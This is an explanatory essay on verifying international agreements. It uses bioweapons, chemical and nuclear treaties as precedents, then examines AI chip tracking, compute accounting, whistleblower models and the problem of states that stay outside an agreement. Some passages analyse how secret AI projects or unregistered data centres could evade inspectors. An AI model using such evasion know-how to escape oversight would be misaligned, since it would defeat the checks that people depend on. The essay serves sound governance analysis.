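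Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the talks ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, and verification was one of its seven subjects. The group closed its December 2025 session without adopting the final report it was supposed to produce, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

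By the end of August 2026, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they settled almost all of the remaining points on what future verification talks should cover. But the day before the session closed, they had not decided whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

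UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's next session for 7–11 December, with no working days after that. Even if the group succeeds, the immediate result will be another working group to discuss verification, with no inspectors yet.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 participating states. Each must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the industrial plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations on site. They confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. Before the pandemic, they also visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

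Routine inspections work well for confirming what a state has declared, but they reveal much less about what it has left out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

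Under the convention, any participating state with such suspicions can demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another participating state. The host may not refuse, though it may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. As Scher notes, no state has ever used this right.

One likely reason is that accusing another government is risky. The accuser may reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, other governments will take its next accusation less seriously. In 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in a Saudi port found none.

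*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and six of them include challenge inspections. The possibility of an inspection may discourage cheating, but nobody can measure this effect. There has not been a single request in almost 30 years, so a state thinking of cheating has less reason to expect an inspection.

### What else inspectors learn

Governments could agree to much more thorough inspections than these, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a "transparency–security trade-off". An inspection that shows whether a state is cheating may also show where its defences are weak, and a rival can use that knowledge to attack it or to build better weapons.

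After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work and also protected Saddam. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

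Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. In each period, a state can spend $k$ on a secret weapon and has a chance $\lambda$ of completing it. Success would be worth $G$ more to the state than what it would get if the agreement collapsed. By keeping the agreement it earns a reward $S$, which it loses if the other side finds out. Monitoring catches an unfinished project with probability $\tau$. If the future counts as much as the present, the state keeps its promise when

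$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because monitors discover the work before the weapon is finished or because the finished weapon becomes known.

When $\lambda = 0.1$, $k = 2$, $S = 20$ and $G = 100$, the state will comply if monitors have at least a 33% chance of catching it in each period. If the weapon is twice as valuable ($G = 200$), they need at least an 89% chance.

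The model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately and can still punish the cheat. That may not hold for a breakthrough in AI, which its owner could hide or use to protect itself from punishment. Without the first $\lambda$ in the formula, the required chances of detection rise from 33% to 44% and from 89% to 100%. An agreement on a technology that might be decisive would therefore need almost perfect detection before the work was finished.

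Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness did not make a state militarily vulnerable, states could always find a level of monitoring that made a deal possible. In practice, too much openness would tempt the monitoring state to break the deal and exploit what it had learned. No deal can work when being confident of compliance requires more monitoring than is safe for the monitored state.

This explains why the great powers limited large warships in the 1920s and 1930s but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors inside them could have detected the change. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

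The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of medium-range missile sites, but their own government eventually decided it couldn't accept them because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor for use at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

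A large AI data centre, like a battleship, takes time to build and is hard to hide. Research on training methods is more like an aircraft factory, because the same people, computers and programs can serve permitted and forbidden projects. An inspector who reads the code also learns trade secrets and perhaps military ones. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the missile sensor, which checks one fact and reveals nothing else.

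Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could also help, if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. But Iraq had reason to distrust even UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's argument depends partly on how they interpret their cases. The three rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they chose them for their wide differences, and each had other obstacles to agreement.

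### The chance that someone talks

A government that cannot send inspectors everywhere can hope that somebody inside a secret project will reveal it. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance a year of exposing the project, whether by defecting, reporting it or making a careless remark. If the participants act independently, the formula from the unilateralist's curse gives the chance that at least one of $n$ people exposes it within a year:

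$$P = 1-(1-0.001)^n$$

A secret project with 1,000 people has a 63% chance of being exposed within a year, compared with 5% for a project with 50. After ten years, the larger project is almost certain to have been exposed, while the smaller one still has a 61% chance of being secret. Here the formula favours the treaty, because it takes only one person to reveal a project.

Biopreparat does not fit this calculation at all. If each of its 30,000 employees had been a possible informant, outsiders should have heard from about 30 of them every year. Most employees probably did ordinary medical work or did not know its purpose, so suppose that only 1,000 understood what the organisation was for. The chance of its staying hidden for 15 years would still have been

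$$0.999^{15{,}000} \approx 0.0000003$$

or about one in three million. Either 0.1% is far too high or these people did not act independently.

Both are probably true. One defection in 15,000 person-years suggests that each person who knew had about a 0.007% chance of defecting in a given year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 informed participants would have only a 6% chance of exposure in a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single event and a guess at how many people knew.

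The participants also had the same reasons to keep quiet. The KGB watched all of them, few could travel abroad, and Alibek later said he had believed that the United States had a secret programme too. Shared reasons like these keep everybody silent while they are strong, and when they weaken, several people may come forward within a short time, as Pasechnik and Alibek did in the last years of the Soviet Union and just after its fall.

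Suppose instead that a government is equally likely to be very good or rather bad at keeping its people quiet. Each participant's yearly chance of exposing the project is 0.001% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so the average is still about 0.1%.

| 1,000 participants | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% each | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Strict or lax government, equally likely | 44% | 55% |

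If participants act independently, a secret project is almost certain to be exposed eventually. If the risk of exposure depends instead on how strict the government is, waiting hardly helps, because a project that stays secret for the first few years probably belongs to a strict government, which can go on hiding it. Ten years without exposure are therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula implies.

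Other cases are just as hard to sum up in one number. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from inspectors for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and Soviet spies penetrated it during the war. Projects that were never exposed are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make exposure look more likely than it is.

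The chance that someone will expose a secret project also differs between countries, because a free press and independent courts make it safer to speak out. If each person's yearly chance of doing so were 0.1% in an open society and 0.01% in a closed one, a project with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year in the open society and a 10% chance in the closed one. If checks relied mainly on informants, violations would be easier to catch in the open society than in its rival, and its government might refuse the agreement for that reason.

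### Ways to check research

Scher starts with three kinds of actor that might violate a ban on AI research. The most capable would be a government running a secret project, perhaps in data centres that nobody else knows about. Established AI companies are also very capable, but they generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

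Scher lists 28 measures in four groups and ranks the measures within each group by priority. The ranking is an informal judgement of how well each measure would work, how expensive and difficult it would be, and how much privacy would be lost.

| Aim | Measures | Ranked first | A precedent for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers | A US financial regulator has paid over $2 billion to informants since 2010 |
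| Checking declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that review all code for forbidden research | Companies already scan code automatically for faults |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing large training runs for new methods | None as close; inspectors would need the developers' code |
| Keeping dangerous systems and methods from spreading | 3 | Preventing the creation of AI that can do AI research | None as close; domestic laws could begin the work |

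Scher's first choices against secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, such as intercepting messages and tracing payments for chips. Governments could begin using both soon because neither needs new technology. Rewards would make each participant more likely to speak, and promising asylum to the participant's whole family would reduce a government's power to intimidate them. This protection matters especially given the example of Biopreparat, where fear probably kept many people silent.

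At declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks. A program could examine all the code and report only whether a project broke the rules, without showing inspectors how the company's products work. Like the missile sensor of 1987, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But inspectors would have to be sure that the program had checked all the code and that nobody had tampered with it, and the AI doing the review would have to be trustworthy. Companies could also have human auditors, like the government inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

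Reviewing large training runs is meant to catch the use of a new training method, even if inspectors missed the research behind it. A small secret group that discovered a better method would want to use a large computing centre to get the full benefit, and under the treaty inspectors would monitor most of those. They could catch the group at that point if they were able to recognise an unfamiliar method. The review offers no protection if the group has a large data centre of its own.

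Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the same cut applied to the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading companies, between 50 and 500 would continue. If they all worked on a single secret project, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, the project's yearly chance of exposure would be between 5% and 39%. Most researchers would have stopped, but those who remained would be harder to find and probably more loyal to one another. Scher says the guess depends on how credible enforcement is, so it cannot be used to show that enforcement would work.

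Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A secret project that needs human experts can be exposed if somebody notices they are missing or one of them talks. If AI systems could do the research, the owner would need only chips and a few people to run them. Assuming each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a year, a staff of ten gives a 1% chance. The best-established way of finding secret projects would lose most of its value, and the research would also be faster.

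### What chip monitoring could show

The first task is therefore to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching the world for hidden data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies make the chips, while a search could miss a large project that a state had divided among several smaller buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed.

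Future chips could also report their approximate location. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. The method depends on each chip having a secret digital key that nobody can copy, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would probably need better protection to keep such a key secure.

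Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre declares all its work and inspectors confirm enough of it to show that too little chip time remains for a violation. They could confirm the work partly by rerunning a sample of it on computers that both sides trust.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations takes

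$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 278{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

which is 0.3% of the year's total. To rule out a single prohibited run, inspectors would have to explain more than 99.7% of the centre's time. An experiment of $10^{21}$ operations, the scale at which people have found many useful ideas, takes only 0.0003%. Compute accounting might therefore become good enough to check a limit on large training runs, but it could not show that nobody had done a forbidden experiment.

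In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept a similar limit. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months and describes six largely separate ways to check them.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some versions common, but serious security problems unsolved |
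| Devices on the connections between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needed further research and new equipment |
| Sensors for power and other measurements | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needed further research, sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Ready, but dependent on how many people know and how loyal they are |
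| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Ready, but dependent on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use, but hard for other states to check |

If each of the six methods had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. In a data centre built with unregistered chips, the three kinds of equipment would have little to record. The other three methods would catch the violation 66% of the time. Even that figure is optimistic, because a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

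Independence is a much safer assumption when inspectors choose what to test at random. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to AI chips that would monitor the main one and prove to outsiders that it had followed the rules. To check the factories, inspectors would test one device in every thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. This is the same figure as in the example with 1,000 informants, but it is more reliable here because the selection is random and the devices cannot influence one another.

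Aarne and Petrie also suggest how two rival blocs of countries could both rely on the equipment. Each bloc would make its own monitoring processor, and a device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Neither bloc could then cheat through a hidden weakness in its own processor. The blocs would still have to agree on the enclosure that protects both processors, and tamper-proof enclosures are harder to verify than software.

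Most of this technology is years away. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use reliably, and another four years to get enough of them into service. If work began at the start of 2027, enough of them would be in service between mid-2032 and 2035. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about devices that engineers could add to existing chips, one version of which might take less than two years to design and test.

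Some simpler methods already work when the owner cooperates. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work, and its errors would be a problem even if everyone were honest. Suppose ten out of 10,000 computing jobs are forbidden and the software misclassifies 5% of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would correctly flag nine or ten forbidden jobs but also about 500 permitted ones, so 98% of its warnings would be false. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look first, but not to justify an accusation.

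Scher and Thiergart argue that, until better equipment exists, greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace the missing technology. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a stronger claim, comparing hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a large run in a known data centre, but it does not apply to a centre that inspectors don't know exists.

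Access also brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the longer governments rely on people instead of equipment that protects secrets, the more each must let its rival see. Smaller trials could help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as somewhat less invasive. It suggests that the United States could use such methods to check where exported chips end up, which would give governments and companies some experience with them before an AI treaty depended on them.

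### Monitoring that governments could abuse

Scher warns that without safeguards, these checks could also enable political repression, block legitimate research or leak secrets. The danger varies a lot between measures. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals almost nothing about any individual. But a system that reads everything people ask an AI model, in order to find forbidden research, would also capture their medical worries and political opinions, and a government could easily reconfigure it to search for something else.

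The false warnings do more harm here than they do for chips. A legitimate computing job that looks suspicious may take its owner a few hours to explain. But a researcher who is wrongly suspected may face a search of her home or a lie-detector test, although scientists have never established that such tests are reliable for screening people. In a country without independent courts, she may have no way to clear her name.

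Proposals by Scher and by Baker and colleagues include several protections. Automated systems could report only possible violations and destroy the rest of what they read. A foreign judge accepted in advance by the government could approve searches. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large computing projects, which would exempt nearly all private users, and would require several parties to agree before anyone used the equipment to shut chips down. These protections are strongest where inspectors from rival states watch each other, and weakest where a government monitors its own people and tells outsiders only the result.

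Limiting monitoring to large projects is the most valuable of these protections, but it conflicts with a complete ban on research because a few researchers with a few chips would go unmonitored. More intrusive measures might find them, but would also produce many false suspicions for each real violation. On present evidence, governments have a good case for inspecting large data centres and the companies that build frontier models, but a weak one for watching everyone who understands machine learning.

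A repressive government may well welcome software that records what its scientists do, while refusing foreign inspectors and punishing anyone who speaks to them. Whistleblower protection is harder for such a government to abuse and is also the measure most likely to uncover a secret project like Biopreparat. Negotiators could therefore insist that any state that monitors its researchers also let them speak privately to international inspectors, and that other participating states offer asylum to those who do.

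## What non-participating states do to an agreement

Inspectors can enter only the states that have agreed to let them in, so even excellent verification reveals little about a state that never joined. Such a state can weaken an agreement by benefiting from other states' restraint without limiting its own research, or by hosting research that the participating states no longer allow. Participating states may also leave if they fear that a state outside the agreement could gain a decisive lead while they hold back.

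A state may do one of these things without the others. A country with no AI industry that stays outside an AI treaty is a free-rider, but it gives other states little reason to worry. A small country with lax laws may attract foreign clinics without threatening anyone's security.

### Free-riding

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a simple economic model to work out how many states will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. In its simplest version, a state that restrains itself pays a cost $c$ and gives every state, including itself, a benefit $b$. The cost is larger than $b$, so no state would do this alone. If $k$ states restrain themselves, each of them ends up with $kb - c$, while each outsider gets $kb$ for nothing. The members decide together, so they restrain themselves only if

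$$kb \ge c$$

The treaty is stable at the smallest whole number $k$ that meets this condition. Suppose $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$ in a world of ten states.

| States restraining themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

In a treaty of three states, each member would lose by restraining itself, so none would do it. In a treaty of four, each member gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and it would get nothing, so it stays. A member of a five-state treaty gains 1.5, but it would get 4 by leaving, because the other four would continue restraining themselves. The treaty therefore settles at four members, however many states exist. With 190 states, universal restraint would be worth about 35,400 in total, and a treaty of four would be worth 746, or about 2% of that.

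Each outsider does eight times as well as a member, so every government would prefer that others join. If governments choose one after another, the early ones refuse and the last four have to join. This gives each government a reason to announce its refusal early.

The others might try to prevent this by threatening to resume their own research if any state stays out. In the ten-state example, the nine remaining members would get 5.5 each by keeping the agreement and nothing by carrying out the threat. They could meet at any time and decide to keep it, so the holdout has little reason to believe the threat. Barrett concludes that free-riding limits cooperation more than cheating does. In this version of the model, members always keep their promises, so better inspections would not bring in a fifth state.

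The threat is believable only when members would lose little by carrying it out, which means the treaty was achieving little for them. In Barrett's example with $b = 1$ and a cost of $c = 149$, all 150 countries can sustain full restraint, but each gains only 1 from it. If the cost were 3.5, each would gain 146.5 from full restraint, but only four would take part.

The model behind the number four treats all states as identical and leaves out trade penalties, so the number is not a forecast. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small coalitions rested on particular mathematical examples. Nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol, which did include trade penalties.

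Without some outside penalty or reward, a government stays in a burdensome treaty only if its departure would lead others to abandon it. With an AI treaty, a departure by the United States or China would probably have that effect, but few other countries' departures would.

### When one developer is enough

In Barrett's model, every state that joins does some good, whatever the others do. The model describes laboratory accidents fairly well, since closing half the laboratories that work on dangerous viruses would reduce the chance of an escape by roughly half.

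*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, describes a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". If that comparison is right, states benefit from restraint only when every capable developer holds back.

Let $B$ be what a state gains if nobody builds the system, and $c$ what it loses by holding back. If all the other capable states are holding back, this one will too as long as

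$$B \ge c$$

A state that leaves the agreement to build the system destroys the safety it would have enjoyed, so it cannot free-ride. With $B = 10$ and $c = 3.5$, each of ten capable states gets 6.5 by staying and nothing by leaving. All ten can therefore remain in the agreement without penalties for leaving, whereas in Barrett's model only four would remain.

But one capable state can ruin the agreement. If it values the safety at only 3, it will go ahead, and the other nine will each have given up 3.5 for nothing. Once they expect this, they will go ahead too. A state may value the safety this little because it doubts the danger rather than because it is selfish. Even ten governments that all fear the technology may fail to agree, because each will hold back only if it trusts the rest to do the same. Better inspections could make a large difference in this case, unlike in Barrett's model.

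The number of capable states therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each state independently has a 99% chance of valuing safety enough. The probability that all of them do is 95% if there are five states, but only 15% if there are 190. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse.

Partial participation in an agreement helps if the remaining outsider might fail to build the system, but protects nobody if that outsider is certain to succeed. If three developers each have an independent 20% chance of building it, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If two of them stop, the chance falls to 20%. Their stopping may also delay the system, since the developer that continues may be the slowest.

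### The nuclear outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though several states outside it have built nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. Pakistan started a weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and worked harder on it after the 1974 test. It tested weapons less than three weeks after India's 1998 tests. Most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, though its government has never confirmed this. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, secretly produced plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

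Pakistan built nuclear weapons partly out of fear of India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The effect was weaker elsewhere. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 despite Israel's weapons, and Japan and South Korea, both under American protection, remained members after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Iraq and Libya, however, started secret programmes. Nuclear technology also spread from non-members to other countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

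Even so, far more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. If Anyone Builds It notes that the treaty, with 191 parties, generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. Nobody can know how many countries would have built weapons without it, and alliances probably prevented some programmes too.

The treaty could work despite these outsiders because none of them gained a decisive lead. The United States and the Soviet Union had far larger arsenals and could deter an attack. A new nuclear state made the world more dangerous, but Argentina still benefited from Brazil's restraint after India had tested a nuclear device.

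The draft AI treaty draws a harsher lesson from the same history. If one superintelligence could kill everybody, a treaty that let four outsiders each build one would fail completely. Critics such as LeCun reject that premise. If advanced AI were dangerous mainly through accidents and misuse, each additional developer would add to the risk, so an agreement that a few states refused to join could still be well worth having.

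### Embryo editing and relocation

Relocation is a different problem, because the outsider may have had no interest in the research until other countries restricted it. Some of the work simply stops. Some moves to places with weaker supervision, where it may be more dangerous than before. If a share $m$ of the work moves and each project is $r$ times as dangerous in its new home, the restriction raises the total risk when

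$$mr > 1$$

A restriction can still do more good than harm if some of the work moves to non-participating states. If half the work moves and the rest stops, the half that moves would have to become more than twice as dangerous for the restriction to do more harm than good. If only a tenth moves, it would have to become more than ten times as dangerous.

Heritable embryo editing is a useful test case because many countries restrict it without a worldwide treaty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, reports that China then changed its law and that He Jiankui spent three years in prison. He has since resumed gene-editing research without government support.

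Several American companies now want to develop the technique. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups that were considering it in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

These companies can do much of their work at home. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Greely explains that no federal statute prohibits editing human embryos in a laboratory, though some states forbid research on embryos. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, has authority once somebody puts an edited embryo into a woman, but Congress has long barred it from even considering such experiments.

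A company would therefore need to move only the final clinical step, which is much easier than moving a whole research programme. Business Standard (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Preventive had raised about $30 million and was exploring places such as the United Arab Emirates, where the rules permit research in this area. The company says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the technique is safe. According to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, the company's founder insists the work is still preclinical.

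Origin takes a more open approach. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes the startup's laboratory in New York, where scientists test editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban and regulators in other countries to allow the treatment. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest.

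So far, nobody has reported that any of these companies has started a pregnancy abroad, and the 2018 case remains the only publicly known one to have led to births. National bans, professional disapproval and the prison sentence may all have helped prevent others. The unsolved safety problems may have helped too, since they would have discouraged many doctors even without a law. If editing becomes safe enough to attract many parents, the incentive to open a clinic abroad will grow while the laws stay the same.

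A fertility clinic is easy to move abroad because it needs only a few specialists and patients who can fly in. American stem-cell scientists with foreign partners also found it easier to continue their work after 2001 than those without. A large AI data centre is much harder to move, although its owners can rent computing power abroad. Researchers who need only a few chips could move as easily as the fertility doctors.

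### How quickly an outsider could catch up

States may leave an agreement because they fear what an outsider will do, even if it has done nothing yet. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. They had not caught another member cheating, so better verification would not have kept them in.

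In AI, the fear depends largely on how long a lead would last if the leader stopped. Scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. People often confuse the two, but the second depends on the follower's own speed.

Suppose the leaders freeze their work and an outsider is 12 months behind. If it advances at half the leaders' former pace, it will reach the frozen frontier in

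$$\frac{12}{0.5} = 24 \text{ months}$$

If the leaders pause with a 12-month lead, an outsider working at their former pace would catch up in 12 months, and one working at a quarter of that pace would take four years. The leaders may not want to wait until the outsider draws level. If they insist on keeping a lead equal to three months of their former progress, they can pause only until the outsider has made up nine months' worth, which would take 18 months at half their former pace. If their initial lead were four months, they could pause for only two months.

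No one publishes reliable figures on how far behind each country is. The best substitute is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading models. *Open-weight models*, from the American research organisation Epoch AI, gives several estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives another. The last column assumes that the leaders stop and the followers continue at half their former pace.

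| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Time to reach a frozen frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | 8 to 14 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | 12 to 14 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had since narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI used different tests and a newer model, so its higher figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

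These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap, which was almost twice as large on private tests. Developers can prepare their models for public tests. If the four-month lag were really eight months, followers at half pace would need 16 months.

A country that is behind may also catch up in one capability but not in another. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. The release alarmed people who were counting on a long lead, but it didn't disprove Amodei's estimate for cyber capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing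 AI models, judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Open weights also give outsiders a better starting point than they could reach alone. A state with no AI industry can download a model a few months behind the frontier. Running the model is much easier than improving it, so the state would get that model's benefits and dangers without necessarily being able to build the next one.

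### When a halt slows the followers too

Followers can advance by discovering methods themselves, copying the leaders' methods, or training their models on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that only their own discoveries can take followers past the leaders, while the other two routes mainly help them catch up.

A halt by the leaders would do little to slow followers at first, because they could still learn from the methods and models already released. Followers already copy quickly. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. But once followers reached the point where the leaders had stopped, they would have nothing left to copy. They would have to pay for their own experiments and rule out the ideas that failed, which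 the leaders had previously done for them.

That would be difficult for companies with few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage. The evidence is patchy, and the reduction varies a lot between skills. Leading companies could also end this help sooner by withdrawing public access to their best models.

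Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gives a reason to expect less from a halt. It argues that Moonshot did well by scaling up known methods and improving its data and tools, and that training on the output of American models contributed at most a little. If so, cutting off access to those models would not slow Moonshot much. But many of the most important methods it used came from OpenAI and Google, so a follower can still depend on the leaders' discoveries even if it doesn't need their models' output.

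### Weak outsiders and leading ones

The danger from states outside an agreement depends mostly on which states they are. Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months of progress beyond today's frontier. The leading state has one close rival, which is six months behind and progressing equally fast. The strongest of the other states is 12 months behind and progressing half as fast.

| Who holds back | Who builds the system first | When |
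|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The leader | After 24 months |
| Everyone except the two leading states | The leader | After 24 months |
| The leader alone | Its close rival | After 30 months |
| Both leading states | The strongest of the others | After 72 months |

An agreement between the two leading states delays the system by four years even though all other states stay out. If the outsider's pace dropped to a quarter once it had nothing left to copy, it would take 24 months to reach the frontier and another 96 to build the system, so the agreement would delay it by eight years. An agreement among all states except the two leaders causes no delay.

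The weak outsider could move faster than this if it stole a leading model, acquired many more chips or had AI systems do its research. The figures also depend on the leaders staying in the agreement as the outsider catches up. Both leaders could see the gap closing, and each would worry that the other was preparing to restart.

When the leading states stay outside an agreement, they benefit from relocation too, because they have the most chips and pay the highest salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A smaller country that banned frontier research while the United States allowed it might lose its best researchers to American companies without making the world safer.

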